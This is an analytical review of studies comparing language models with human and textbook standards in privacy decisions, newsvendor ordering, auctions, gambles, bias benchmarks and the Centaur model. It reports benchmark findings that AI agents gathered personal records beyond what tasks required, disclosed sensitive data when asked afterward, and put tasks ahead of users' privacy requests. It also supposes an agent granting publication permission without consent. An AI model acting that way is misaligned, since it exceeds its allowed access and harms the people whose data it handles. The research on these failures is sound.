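A description focused on the questionnaire's topics made the simulated people unrealistically careful about privacy. With that description, 754 of 759 gave the most protective answer to a question about shredding or burning personal documents. With the more general description, 461 did, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

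Li and colleagues also wrote a prompt based on theories of how people make privacy decisions. It described people as making quick judgments that balance benefit, trust, effort and risk, and as valuing convenience as well as privacy. On average across four models, the prompt raised behavior scores by 3.1 points and relationship scores by 3.4, but lowered attitude scores by 1.9. People tend to give idealized answers to questions about their attitudes, but the prompt made simulated people hedge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a questionnaire about security, for example, "convenience" appeared in 75 of 209 responses with the prompt and 2 of 209 without it. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt brought the models' reasoning closer to how people act than to how they say they would act.

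A more human-sounding explanation doesn't always come with a different decision. In a test about admitting to shoplifting, 13 of 100 simulated people mentioned a "benefit" under the standard prompt and 61 did under the new one, but most refused to admit it under both prompts (79 and 90 of 100). The behavior formula also rewards exaggeration, so a three-point gain could mean that simulated people responded more strongly to the situation without behaving more like real people.

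### Can a model predict one person's answers?

A model can reproduce a group's overall behavior without predicting what each member will do. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested individual predictions with data on 1,000 real people from five studies of privacy and AI. It gave nine models information about each person's experience with AI, general privacy attitudes and, where available, demographics. The models then predicted the person's answers to between seven and ten questions, such as how often they tell a chatbot their name or phone number. The models were not given any of the person's previous answers to such questions, which some privacy assistants learn from.

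A prediction counts as correct if

|prediction − actual answer| ≤ 0.15 × the range of the scale.

On a scale from 0 to 100, a model's answer counts as correct if it is within 15 points of the right answer. On a four- or five-point scale, only the exact answer counts, because neighboring answers are at least a quarter of the range apart.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4 percent of the time when given information about a person's experience and attitudes, and 36.3 percent of the time when given no information about the person. Flemings and Annavaram compared this with always predicting the most common answer to each question, which was right 48.8 percent of the time.

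The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers worked out the most common answers from all the participants, including the people whose answers they were predicting, while the models were given no one's answers. But it still helps interpret the 40.4 percent, since a company that has already surveyed its users could beat the best model by counting their answers. The model's advantage is that it can make predictions before anyone has run a survey.

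The benefit of personal information also depends on how far off a prediction can be and still count as correct. Personal information helped Gemini 3.1 Pro predict the exact answer, but it would hardly help if predictions could be off by a quarter of the scale, which is one answer on a five-point scale. The model would then be right 62.7 percent of the time with the information and 62.3 percent without it.

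Models often predicted people's privacy decisions less accurately from their stated attitudes than from their experience with AI. Gemini 3 Flash was right 38.6 percent of the time when given only a person's attitudes and 39.3 percent when given only their experience. Gemma 4 31B did slightly better with attitudes. Flemings and Annavaram attribute the weakness of attitudes to the privacy paradox. Their data are poorly suited to showing a gap between attitudes and behavior, because the answers they call behavior also come from questionnaires. In one study, people rated whether it would be appropriate to share their chat histories. In another, they imagined living in 2049 and chose what an AI assistant could access.

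A simpler explanation is that general attitudes are a poor guide to specific situations, as Solove argues about people. Also, the attitudes in the study of chatbots in group chats were beliefs about which messages and personal details a chatbot can see. Those beliefs had little to do with concern, because someone can know that a chatbot reads every message without minding it.

The models scored lowest on people with little concern about privacy and a lot of experience with AI. Four leading models averaged 36.5 percent for this group. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that models overestimate how willing heavy AI users are to share their data.

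Prompts based on privacy theories gave no meaningful improvement here, unlike in SP-ABCBench, but both the wording and the task were different. In SP-ABCBench, a prompt can raise a behavior score by making a whole simulated group more sensitive to its situation, but this doesn't help a model tell one person from another.

### Do a model's values predict its choices?

A model might also connect privacy attitudes to behavior differently than people do. Cheng and Wang (2025), in *(How) Can LLMs Enhance Privacy Research?*, found that language models often expressed more concern about privacy than people did, yet shared more in real scenarios, which is an exaggerated form of the privacy paradox. These models would look too cautious if tested only on attitudes and too careless if tested only on behavior.

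The size of this gap can be hard to define when two values conflict. Someone who cares about both privacy and helping others may agree to share health data during an epidemic. That choice fits their concern for others but goes against their concern for privacy, so a single measure of consistency depends on which value the researcher picks.

*Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict* (Chen, Yu and Hu, 2026) instead tests whether each value affects a model's choices in the same direction as it does in people. Ten models completed questionnaires on privacy concern, willingness to help others, and acceptance of data sharing for public health. Each model completed them 100 times. In studies of people, those who are more concerned about privacy accept less data sharing, and those who are more willing to help others accept more.

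The researchers estimated six such relationships for each model. For a relationship with estimated strength β and standard error SE, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, they calculated

loss = −ln Φ(a × β / SE),

where a is +1 if the human relationship is positive and −1 if it is negative. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here turns the estimate into a level of confidence, between 0 and 1, that the model's relationship has the human direction. The average of the six losses is the Value–Action Alignment Rate. Despite the name, lower values are better.

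GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored between 0.11 and 0.23, which Chen and colleagues call strong alignment. Amazon's Titan scored 0.47, or moderate alignment, and four other models scored between 0.86 and 4.91. The researchers could not estimate the relationships from GPT-4's and DeepSeek-R1's answers. A model's average answers could be close to the human averages even when its relationships differed from the human ones. Mistral 7B was about as close to the human averages as some of the strongly aligned models, but it scored 2.27.

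Chen and colleagues' labels overstate alignment. If a model's values had no relationship with its choices, β would be 0, Φ would be 0.5 and the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69, which their scale counts as moderate alignment. GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss was 0.86, which they call weak alignment, even though it is worse than the loss for no relationship.

This score also omits the size of the human effect. Running a model more times shrinks the standard error, so even a tiny relationship in the right direction can score close to a perfect 0. If β is half its standard error after 100 runs, the loss is 0.37. With 1,600 runs and the same β, the standard error would be a quarter as large and the loss would be 0.02.

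The comparison with people is also imprecise because human studies measure differences between people with different values, whereas the 100 runs come from the same model and differ mainly by chance. Giving GPT-4o the data-sharing questionnaire before the one about its values also raised its score from 0.11 to above 1.

### What counts as a violation?

Even a perfect match to human behavior would not show whether a model should have shared the data. Judging that requires a norm, and many privacy researchers take theirs from contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Whether sharing information fits the norms of its setting depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what it concerns and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor can properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist in confidence, but sending it to the patient's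 employer would normally be a violation, even if the employer did nothing with it.

Researchers can identify norms by asking people. In one of the studies behind *PrivacySim*, 300 American ChatGPT users judged scenarios in which someone shared their chat histories. The scenarios varied the recipient, the purpose, the topic of the chats, and terms such as consent and anonymity. The ratings depended heavily on who received the data and why, and consent or anonymity did not fully make up for a sensitive combination of the other factors. Norms found this way still come from people, but they reflect what people judge appropriate rather than what they disclose themselves.

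*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines contextual integrity with data minimization, the principle in European privacy law that organizations should collect only the personal data they need. The researchers tested ten AI agents on 1,182 tasks with invented records, in settings such as hospitals, banks and schools. Before the test, they listed the information an agent needed to complete each task correctly. A lookup counts as a violation if it gives the agent personal data that is not on the list, even if the agent never shares that data.

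In one task, an agent needs two lab results from a patient's record. It can request only those two fields or the whole record, which includes the patient's national ID number and home address. In another, a user asks for a scholarship report in a Word document. An agent that also opens a spreadsheet with the same name will receive details of the student's psychiatric treatment. Every task can be completed without a violation.

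An agent that refused to do anything would never commit a violation, so Zhang and colleagues also report the rate among completed tasks. These are their results for five of the agents:

| Model | Tasks completed | Violations, all tasks | Violations, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 48.7% |
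| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 53.9% |

Among the ten agents, those that completed more tasks generally collected more unnecessary data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with fewer than half as many violations, so an agent can be useful without collecting so much data. Telling agents to avoid unnecessary data lowered the overall violation rate from 20.6 to 11.8 percent for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2 to 36.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

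The researchers also tested whether agents would reveal sensitive information when asked about it after the task. Agents did so in 17 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the model. Some of these disclosures came from agents that had not committed a violation during the task, so this rate does not measure excessive collection.

Under this benchmark's strict norm, information that would only help an agent check its work counts as unnecessary, although a careful human assistant might well open a second file to confirm a figure. Because the benchmark has no human results for comparison, it can show that an agent collected more information than the rule allows, but not that it collected more than a person would in the same job.

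*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2026) applies privacy norms to models that control robots or other physical agents. Its benchmark, EAPrivacy, has four levels, in which models have to handle sensitive objects, adapt to changing surroundings, balance a task against a privacy constraint, and resolve conflicts between privacy and social norms. What counts as a failure differs between levels.

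The best model in EAPrivacy, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right only 59 percent of the time when the surroundings changed. When a task came with a privacy request, models prioritized the task in up to 86 percent of cases. In high-stakes conflicts between privacy and an important social norm, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku disregarded the social norm more than 15 percent of the time. Because a model can fail these conflicts by protecting privacy too much, it could not pass EAPrivacy by always putting privacy first, whereas an agent that never collected anything would have no violations in *PrivacyPeek*.

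### Is disclosing more under control a success or a failure?

Brandimarte and colleagues found that people disclose more when they have more control over publication. SP-ABCBench includes a test of this effect. Simulated people taking an anonymous survey decide whether to say if they have ever fantasized about something they were ashamed of. One group learns only that the researchers will use the answers in a report. The other group can also review their answers at the end and choose which ones to include.

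Suppose 60 percent answer honestly without this control and 80 percent do with it. The ratio should be 80/60, or 1.33, and the group should score 53, slightly more than a group that ignored the control. But the appendix defines the ratio for this test the other way around, as disclosure with low control divided by disclosure with high control, and still says that a ratio above 1 matches the human effect. One of these statements must be wrong. If the benchmark's code also calculates the ratio this way, the ratio would be 0.75 and the group would score 37.5, so behaving like people would lower its score.

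The simulated people can answer the question and later keep the answer out of the report. This extra control makes answering less risky, so by a normative standard it is sensible to disclose more, provided they trust the researchers. Brandimarte and colleagues' participants went further and gave permission to publish more of their answers. The SP-ABCBench test ends before that decision, so it may give models credit for simulating a reasonable choice instead of the paradox.

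Suppose an AI agent is filling in the survey for a user. It leaves the embarrassing question blank if answering automatically allows publication, but when the form has a separate box for permission to publish, it answers and ticks the box. This is the same inconsistency as in Brandimarte and colleagues' tick-box experiment. Under contextual integrity, the problem is that the agent ticked the box without the user's consent, which could have made publication proper. If we extended the rule in *PrivacyPeek* from collecting data to disclosing it, answering would be a violation whenever the agent could complete the survey without doing so, whether or not the form had a box.

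A survey company could use a good human-match score as evidence that letting participants review their answers will make them more willing to respond. The company could not use the score to estimate how much more willing, because the behavior formula leaves out the size of the human effect. The score also would not show that participants benefit from responding, and Li and colleagues state that their benchmark does not endorse simulated behavior as correct. A low violation rate would be a reason to let the agent fill in forms for users who agree with the norm behind the test, but it would not help the company predict how many participants will answer.

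## Do current models decide like people or like the textbook?

Researchers can calculate the right answer for many business decisions, which they can rarely do for questions about privacy. In the newsvendor problem, a vendor has to order newspapers before knowing how many customers will want one, and unsold copies are worthless. A short formula gives the most profitable order, and people deviate from it predictably. A researcher can therefore give a model the same problem and check whether its orders are closer to the formula's or to people's.

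### Ordering newspapers

Let p be the price of a newspaper, c its cost to the vendor, q the number ordered and D the number customers want. Then

profit = p × min(q, D) − c × q.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, used a version in which D is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. One more copy sells only if demand exceeds q, which has a probability of 1 − q/300. The vendor should keep adding copies as long as the expected income from the next one, p × (1 − q/300), is greater than its cost. The two are equal at

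q* = 300 × (p − c) / p.

Suppose a newspaper sells for $4. A vendor who orders q copies sells q − q²/600 of them on average, which gives these profits:

| Cost per copy | Best order | Expected profit from the best order | Expected profit from ordering 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 225 | $337.50 | $300.00 |
| $3 | 75 | $37.50 | $0 |

Experiments starting with one by Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon in 2000 have found that people's orders drift from the optimum toward average demand, which is 150 here. People order too few copies when the profit margin is high and too many when it is low. Risk aversion can't explain why they order too many, because a cautious vendor would order fewer than the optimal 75.

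People also chase demand, ordering more after a busy round and less after a slow one, even when the rounds are unrelated. This alone can produce the drift. A vendor who starts from the best order and moves a third of the way toward the last round's demand will order 200 high-margin copies on average instead of 225, and 100 low-margin copies instead of 75. The habit costs just under $10 a round in both cases, which is 3 percent of the profit on the high-margin newspaper but about a quarter on the low-margin one.

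Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet place orders for 30 rounds. The models' orders clustered tightly around the optimum, while people's orders varied widely from round to round and were often far from it.

### Steady prices that weren't optimal

The same three models also played the seller in 60 rounds of a second-price auction. The seller sets a minimum price, and the highest bidder wins if their bid reaches it. The winner pays the second-highest bid or the minimum price, whichever is greater. Each model played 40 sellers, and each seller had the age, gender and field of study of a real participant.

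In theory, the best minimum price doesn't depend on the number of bidders. With one bidder, a minimum price of r earns r times the chance that the bidder will pay it. For the bidders described in the models' instructions, who would pay 25 on average, that is

r × (1 − (r/100)^(1/3)),

which is highest when r is about 42. The last two rows of the table show what a seller could expect from always setting that price, or from setting no minimum at all.

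| Seller | Average minimum price | Standard deviation | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |
| Best fixed price | 42 | 0 | 37.7 |
| No minimum | 0 | 0 | 33.2 |

Feng and colleagues describe the models as converging on rational, profit-maximizing behavior, which fits the newspaper orders but not the auction. A model can vary less than people without being close to the textbook answer, and in the auction the models earned little more than a seller who sets no minimum price. With only one bidder, GPT-4o set an average minimum of 2, which would earn about 1.5, while the best price would earn 10.5. The models still made slightly more profit than people, who kept raising their minimum as the number of bidders grew.

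The models' lack of variety is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them to simulate people. Feng and colleagues measured variety in bits. Choosing equally often between two prices scores 1 bit, and choosing equally often among four scores 2 bits. Only a quarter of people scored below 2 bits, while the models rarely scored above 1.2.

The models became more human-like when they were shown a real person's first 30 rounds and asked to continue in the same way. The researchers measured the distance between the distribution of the model's prices and that of the person's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance fell from 0.62 to 0.31, although the models still varied less than people. When the models were told to maximize profit instead, the distance was about 0.40, even if they were also told that one price was best for any number of bidders. The human examples moved the models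 toward human prices even when the task was to do better than the human.

The training that follows text prediction, which rewards models for good answers, seems the likelier reason that they vary so little. Feng and colleagues suggest instead that learning to predict text favors the most probable answer. This is doubtful because prediction alone should teach a model the spread of people's answers. If 70 percent of people would set a price of 20 and 30 percent would set 60, a model predicts best by giving those prices probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. The models also behaved much the same at every setting the researchers tried for temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

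### Reasoning and conversational models

Newer models differ in how they make decisions. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. For each way of presenting a choice, they recorded how often each model and the human participants picked a given option. They then calculated how closely the models' rates correlated with people's rates and with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff.

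The models formed two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, behaved much like the payoff maximizer. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the maximizer, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5. The conversational models were only slightly more like people than the reasoning models were. Among leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at 0.42.

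Conversational models often changed their answers when the researchers listed the same options in a different order. Reasoning models rarely did, and people were far more like the reasoning models. So the mistakes conversational models make aren't necessarily ones that people make.

Ge and colleagues were surprised that people also seemed more consistent than conversational models when gains became losses. Their measure may partly explain this, because it gives a perfect score when the share of people who pick an option in the gain version equals the share who reject it in the loss version. A payoff maximizer gets a perfect score because turning every gain into an equal loss makes the better option the worse one. But a group that plays safe with gains and gambles with losses, as prospect theory describes, can also get one.

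The researchers sometimes replaced the stated odds with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs, such as fifteen of $100 and five of $0. Conversational models then chose much more like people and much less like the payoff maximizer, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little. People moved closer to the payoff maximizer when they saw a history, so the models' greater resemblance to people came partly from this change in people's choices.

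Most models also chose more like the payoff maximizer when they had to justify their choice in one sentence. Asking for a mathematical justification often undid some of this improvement, especially in conversational models.

The results come from variations on only three pairs of gambles. The payoff maximizer is also a stricter standard than expected utility theory, so a consistently cautious model could satisfy the theory but score poorly here.

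### What deliberate reasoning changes

Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of the same open models to find out what separates the two groups. Training in mathematical reasoning appeared to cause the difference. For example, the standard version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaved like a payoff maximizer.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models that reason in writing before they answer with models that answer immediately. Across several model families, reasoning made choices fit the conditions of expected utility theory more often. The researchers then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. They offered it a sure amount S or a gamble with a probability p of winning G, and calculated the difference in average payoff,

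Δ = p × G − S.

For a choice between $5 and a 10 percent chance of $100, Δ is $5. They fitted the model's choices to the curve

chance of gambling = 1 / (1 + e^−(τΔ + b)),

where b is a general liking for gambling and τ measures how sharply the model responds to Δ. If b is 0 and Δ is 50 cents, someone with a τ of 1 gambles 62 percent of the time and someone with a τ of 10 gambles 99 percent of the time. Qwen3's curve was close to a step, since it almost always gambled when Δ was positive and almost never when it was negative. It also treated probabilities at nearly face value and gave losses little extra weight.

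Reasoning did not make every choice match the textbook. Qwen3 strongly preferred a bet with known even odds to one with unknown odds, as many people do. People also tend to value something more once they own it (the endowment effect), as the gift-card shoppers did. Qwen3 valued things less once it owned them, which matches neither typical human behavior nor the textbook.

Tak and colleagues also tried to make the model behave like a frightened person, since fear tends to make people choose safer options. When a prompt described even mild fear, the model never gambled, however good the odds. When the researchers instead altered the model's internal activity in a direction associated with fear, it became more cautious but still responded to the payoff, which is a more human pattern, though this method was less reliable. Asking a model to play a nervous investor may therefore exaggerate how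 fear affects decisions.

### High scores by a different route

A model can also score well against a textbook standard by doing something few sensible people would do. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with 360 people (average age 19) on three psychological tests. In one test, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player guesses the color of the box and bets 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95 percent of their points.

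The answer key for this test says to choose the more common color and always bet 95 percent. With six red boxes and four blue ones, a bet on red wins 60 percent of the time, so betting more always raises the average score. But someone who starts with 100 points and bets 95 has only 5 left after a single loss. Suppose a player values each doubling of their points equally, which expected utility theory allows. Their best bets are much smaller and depend on the odds:

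| Boxes of each color | Chance of winning | Bet in the answer key | Best bet if each doubling is worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 95% | 25% |
| 7 and 3 | 70% | 95% | 50% |
| 8 and 2 | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 95% | 75% |

People bet about a quarter of their points when the odds were poor and considerably more as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet around 90 percent regardless of the odds and got the highest scores. GPT-4o usually bet less than half, and Gemini 1.5 Pro less than 30 percent, but neither adjusted its bets to the odds as much as people did. The researchers note that the strategy in the answer key is not typical of healthy people, and that failing to adjust bets to risk can be a sign of addiction or depression. People were worse at picking the more common color, but their bets may have been more sensible than those of the top-scoring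 models.

In another test, players drew cards from four decks and had to learn which ones paid best over time. All five models learned to choose the better decks faster than people did. By the end, people split their choices about equally between the two good decks, while each model favored one of them.

In the third test, players sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning. Four of the five models made more correct matches than people. When those four made mistakes, they were usually still following the old rule. People more often made errors unrelated to it. A benchmark that recorded only the number of correct answers would not show this difference.

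### Did larger models become more human-like?

Bini and colleagues tested models released in 2023 and 2024 and found opposite trends for questions about preferences and questions about beliefs. The six preference questions covered tasks such as choosing between a sure amount and a gamble, and the ten belief questions covered tasks such as estimating probabilities.

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Claude 2 mostly gave the human-like answer on one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and the large Claude 3 Opus on four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. The larger models also did better at forecasting a series of numbers, because they were less likely to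 overestimate how long a high or low value would last.

The trend toward human-like preferences has not continued in reasoning models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to maximizing average payoff in the experiment by Ge and colleagues, which tested the same kind of preferences. Among the open models in that study, larger ones still tended to be closer to both people and the payoff maximizer.

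These findings don't directly contradict each other, partly because the studies score answers differently. Bini and colleagues never count an answer as both human-like and rational, whereas a model's correlations with people and with the payoff maximizer can rise at the same time.

### Where do human-like biases come from?

Bini and colleagues suspect that models acquire human-like preferences when developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Ge and colleagues found some evidence against this when they examined versions of open models saved after each stage of training. The stage that teaches a model to favor the answers people prefer had no consistent effect on choices between gambles. Ge and colleagues suggest that the difference between conversational and reasoning models arises earlier, when developers train them on example answers.

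Another possibility is that models copy what they have read about people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and gave similar examples. The models then chose between a safe payment and a lottery that would pay 10 units of one currency or the other.

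When the safe payment was also 10, the model accepted it in the currency people liked but not in the other one in 37.5 percent of runs. This figure fell to 17 percent when the safe payment was only 5. The models therefore copied people's taste, though less often when that meant accepting a smaller payment.

Copying a taste may be reasonable, because people might have a good reason to like Tenits. The researchers changed the examples so that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Someone who valued a Tenit and a Tana equally would make the same choice, so it isn't evidence of a taste for Tenits. The models still favored Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o always inferred in its explanations that people preferred Tenits.

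The models were similarly uncritical of statistics. After a prompt described an experiment in which people had turned down many coin flips that could win $6 or lose a few dollars, the models became more reluctant to risk a loss on the same flips. The effect was almost the same whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583.

In the last experiment, the models read abstracts of real research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Someone who weighs losses λ times as heavily will accept an even chance of winning $6 or losing L only if

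6 > λ × L.

Without an abstract, GPT-4o's average λ was 1.09, so it would typically accept a possible loss of $5. After it read an abstract reporting strong loss aversion in people, its average λ was 1.79, so it would typically reject a possible loss of even $4. After an abstract reporting almost no loss aversion, the average was 1.04. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases can become self-fulfilling, because models that read about a bias may adopt it.

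This last result is weaker than it looks because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which they could reasonably take as an instruction to choose as the people in the abstract had. The currency experiments did not include this instruction, so they are better evidence of copying. But all the experiments put the human behavior in the prompt, so they show that a model can pick up a bias from text it is given. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that models acquire biases in the same way during training.

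### Do models exaggerate human biases?

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models exaggerate human biases, and that many of these biases are getting worse with each generation of models. They also think that training models on human preferences hides these biases, because the models learn to give unbiased answers when asked directly but still make biased decisions.

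Much of the cited evidence concerns social prejudice. In one study, several models read the same content in Standard American English and African American English. The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to low-status jobs and to convict them of crimes. The stereotypes behind these judgments were more negative than any that people now willingly express.

That is a serious failure, but it doesn't show that models exaggerate human prejudice. It compares what models do when race is not mentioned with what people say openly, and people also have prejudices they don't admit to. To test for exaggeration, researchers would need to give people and models the same decisions.

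The studies of gambles did this, and their results vary by type of model. Conversational models were more sensitive than people to the order of the options, and Qwen3 refused every gamble when given a prompt about fear. These results support the claim, but the reasoning models were less biased than people on the same gambles. Marin-Llobet and colleagues may still be right about social prejudice, since a model that calculates average payoffs correctly can still be unfair to a job applicant.

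They also cite models' preference for text written by other models, a bias that is unlikely to come from human writing. Removing human prejudice from the training data would not be enough to eliminate such a bias.

### Which answer keys hold up?

Some of the largest studies of bias in models do not compare them with people. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and collected over 2.8 million answers. The models' average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8 percent for o4-mini to 57.3 percent for the smallest version of Qwen2.5. Larger models gave fewer biased answers, though most of the improvement came below 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

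Several of the answer keys are sound. In one example, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11 percent death rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. The first surgeon's patients survive 89 percent of the time, so anyone who wants to survive should choose that surgeon.

Other answer keys have the faults that Gigerenzer complained about. One example is a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 on average, and the key marks choosing the sure 100 as bias. But under expected utility theory, the sure 100 is the rational choice for someone who has only 60 coins and values each doubling of them equally.

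In another example, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress pants and a shirt. The key counts it as bias to guess that the second person is the therapist, on the grounds that either is equally likely. That is true only before we look at the clothes. Suppose 60 percent of electricians and 5 percent of therapists wear overalls to such a meeting, while 10 percent of electricians and 50 percent of therapists wear dress pants. The probability that the person in overalls is the electrician is then

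(0.60 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.10) ≈ 0.98.

The figures are invented, but any realistic ones would favor the same guess. The laws of probability support the answer that the key marks as biased, though there may be good ethical reasons to avoid judging people by their clothes, especially when hiring.

These answer keys can affect which model looks best. Averaged over all eight biases, o4-mini avoided the biased answer 82.2 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 82.1 percent. Without the two categories these examples come from, GPT-4.1 leads by 88.2 to 84.2 percent. Some questions in those categories may be better than the examples, but a 0.1-point difference is no reason to prefer o4-mini.

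*Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people, but it takes the human scores from earlier publications instead of testing people on the same questions. Its rationality scores combine accuracy on reasoning problems with questionnaires in which a model rates itself on statements about how much it enjoys thinking or how carefully it makes decisions. A good self-rating is weak evidence of good decisions, as research on privacy attitudes has shown for people.

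The benchmark's games use another norm. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Zhou and colleagues score a model as more rational the more often it betrays in a single round. They also score it as more rational for keeping money instead of contributing to a shared fund. Most models scored below people on these games, and the researchers conclude that games are too complex for the models. But a model could also score low because it prefers to cooperate. In another part of the benchmark, where players meet repeatedly without a fixed end, cooperation raises a model's score, and nearly all the models beat people.

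In these games, each model plays against a copy of itself. If both copies follow the same rule, each earns more by always cooperating than by always betraying. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes cooperation rational in a single round, so a benchmark that rewards betrayal depends on one side of that dispute being right. The accuracy scores don't have this problem, and developers would learn more from seeing them separately.

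### Do the two scores rise together?

The answer depends heavily on which problems researchers choose. In the study by Ge and colleagues, people's choices correlated at only 0.14 with those of the payoff maximizer, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to choose differently from it. A model that matched the payoff maximizer perfectly would therefore correlate at only 0.14 with people.

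Below that extreme, a model has more freedom. If its correlation with the payoff maximizer is e, and people's is r, then its correlation with people can be at most

r × e + √((1 − r²) × (1 − e²)).

With r at 0.14, the limits are:

| Model's correlation with the payoff maximizer | Highest possible correlation with people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 |

These limits are approximate because the researchers did not ask people for every type of explanation they asked models for. Even so, conversational models were well below them. Their correlations with the payoff maximizer were under 0.5, low enough that they could have been very similar to people, but none of the leading models scored above 0.42 on that similarity. They had room to improve on both scores, so larger open models could come closer to both standards than smaller ones.

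Reasoning training usually makes a model's choices much closer to the payoff maximizer's and slightly less like people's. For the best reasoning models, this trade-off is now partly mathematical, because a model whose choices have a correlation near 1 with the maximizer's can hardly resemble people on these gambles. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is the newest leading commercial model in these studies, but later models that reason better would face the same limit.

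On questions about beliefs, a model's scores for accuracy and for matching people can rise together as long as most people answer correctly. Once a model is as accurate as people, further improvement means answering correctly where people make mistakes, which lowers its match with them.

Reasoning doesn't always make a model less human-like, however. The reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, was much closer to the payoff maximizer than the conversational version was, and also slightly closer to people.

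## When is matching people the right target?

A model can't always match both human behavior and normative standards, so developers sometimes have to choose. Matching people is the obvious target when a model replaces human subjects in an experiment. Some researchers also recommend it for questions about humor or morality, arguing that these questions have no correct answer.

### Centaur

Centaur is one of the most ambitious attempts to match people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into a text dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. They trained the model to predict only the participants' choices, not the instructions around them.

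Centaur was trained on data from 90 percent of each experiment's participants and tested on the rest. For every choice in the test, the model gave a probability q to the option the person picked. Its score is the average of −ln q, so lower is better. A probability of 90 percent scores 0.11, and 50 percent scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. It beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

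A perfect predictor would not score 0, because people are partly unpredictable. Someone who knew that 84 percent of people take the sure 500 in the 1979 gain problem, but nothing about the individuals, would average

−(0.84 × ln 0.84 + 0.16 × ln 0.16) ≈ 0.44

on that problem and could do no better. Centaur's average therefore means little without an estimate of how predictable people were in these experiments, which Binz and colleagues also provide.

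In this test, Centaur was given each person's earlier choices, so it may have done well partly by learning their habits. Binz and colleagues also ran a harder test in which Centaur completed whole experiments itself, with its own earlier choices in place of a person's. In a game with two slot machines, it earned 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. It also predicted people better than plain Llama did in experiments outside its training data, including logic problems, which Psych-101 does not include.

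### Does it matter how the model does it?

Critics object that a good fit does not show that Centaur decides as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that two systems can perform the same function with entirely different mechanisms. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a theory of the mind should rule out some behavior. Every serious theory of memory, for example, rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could have learned that pattern as easily as the real one, so its fit to human data does not explain why human memory works as it does.

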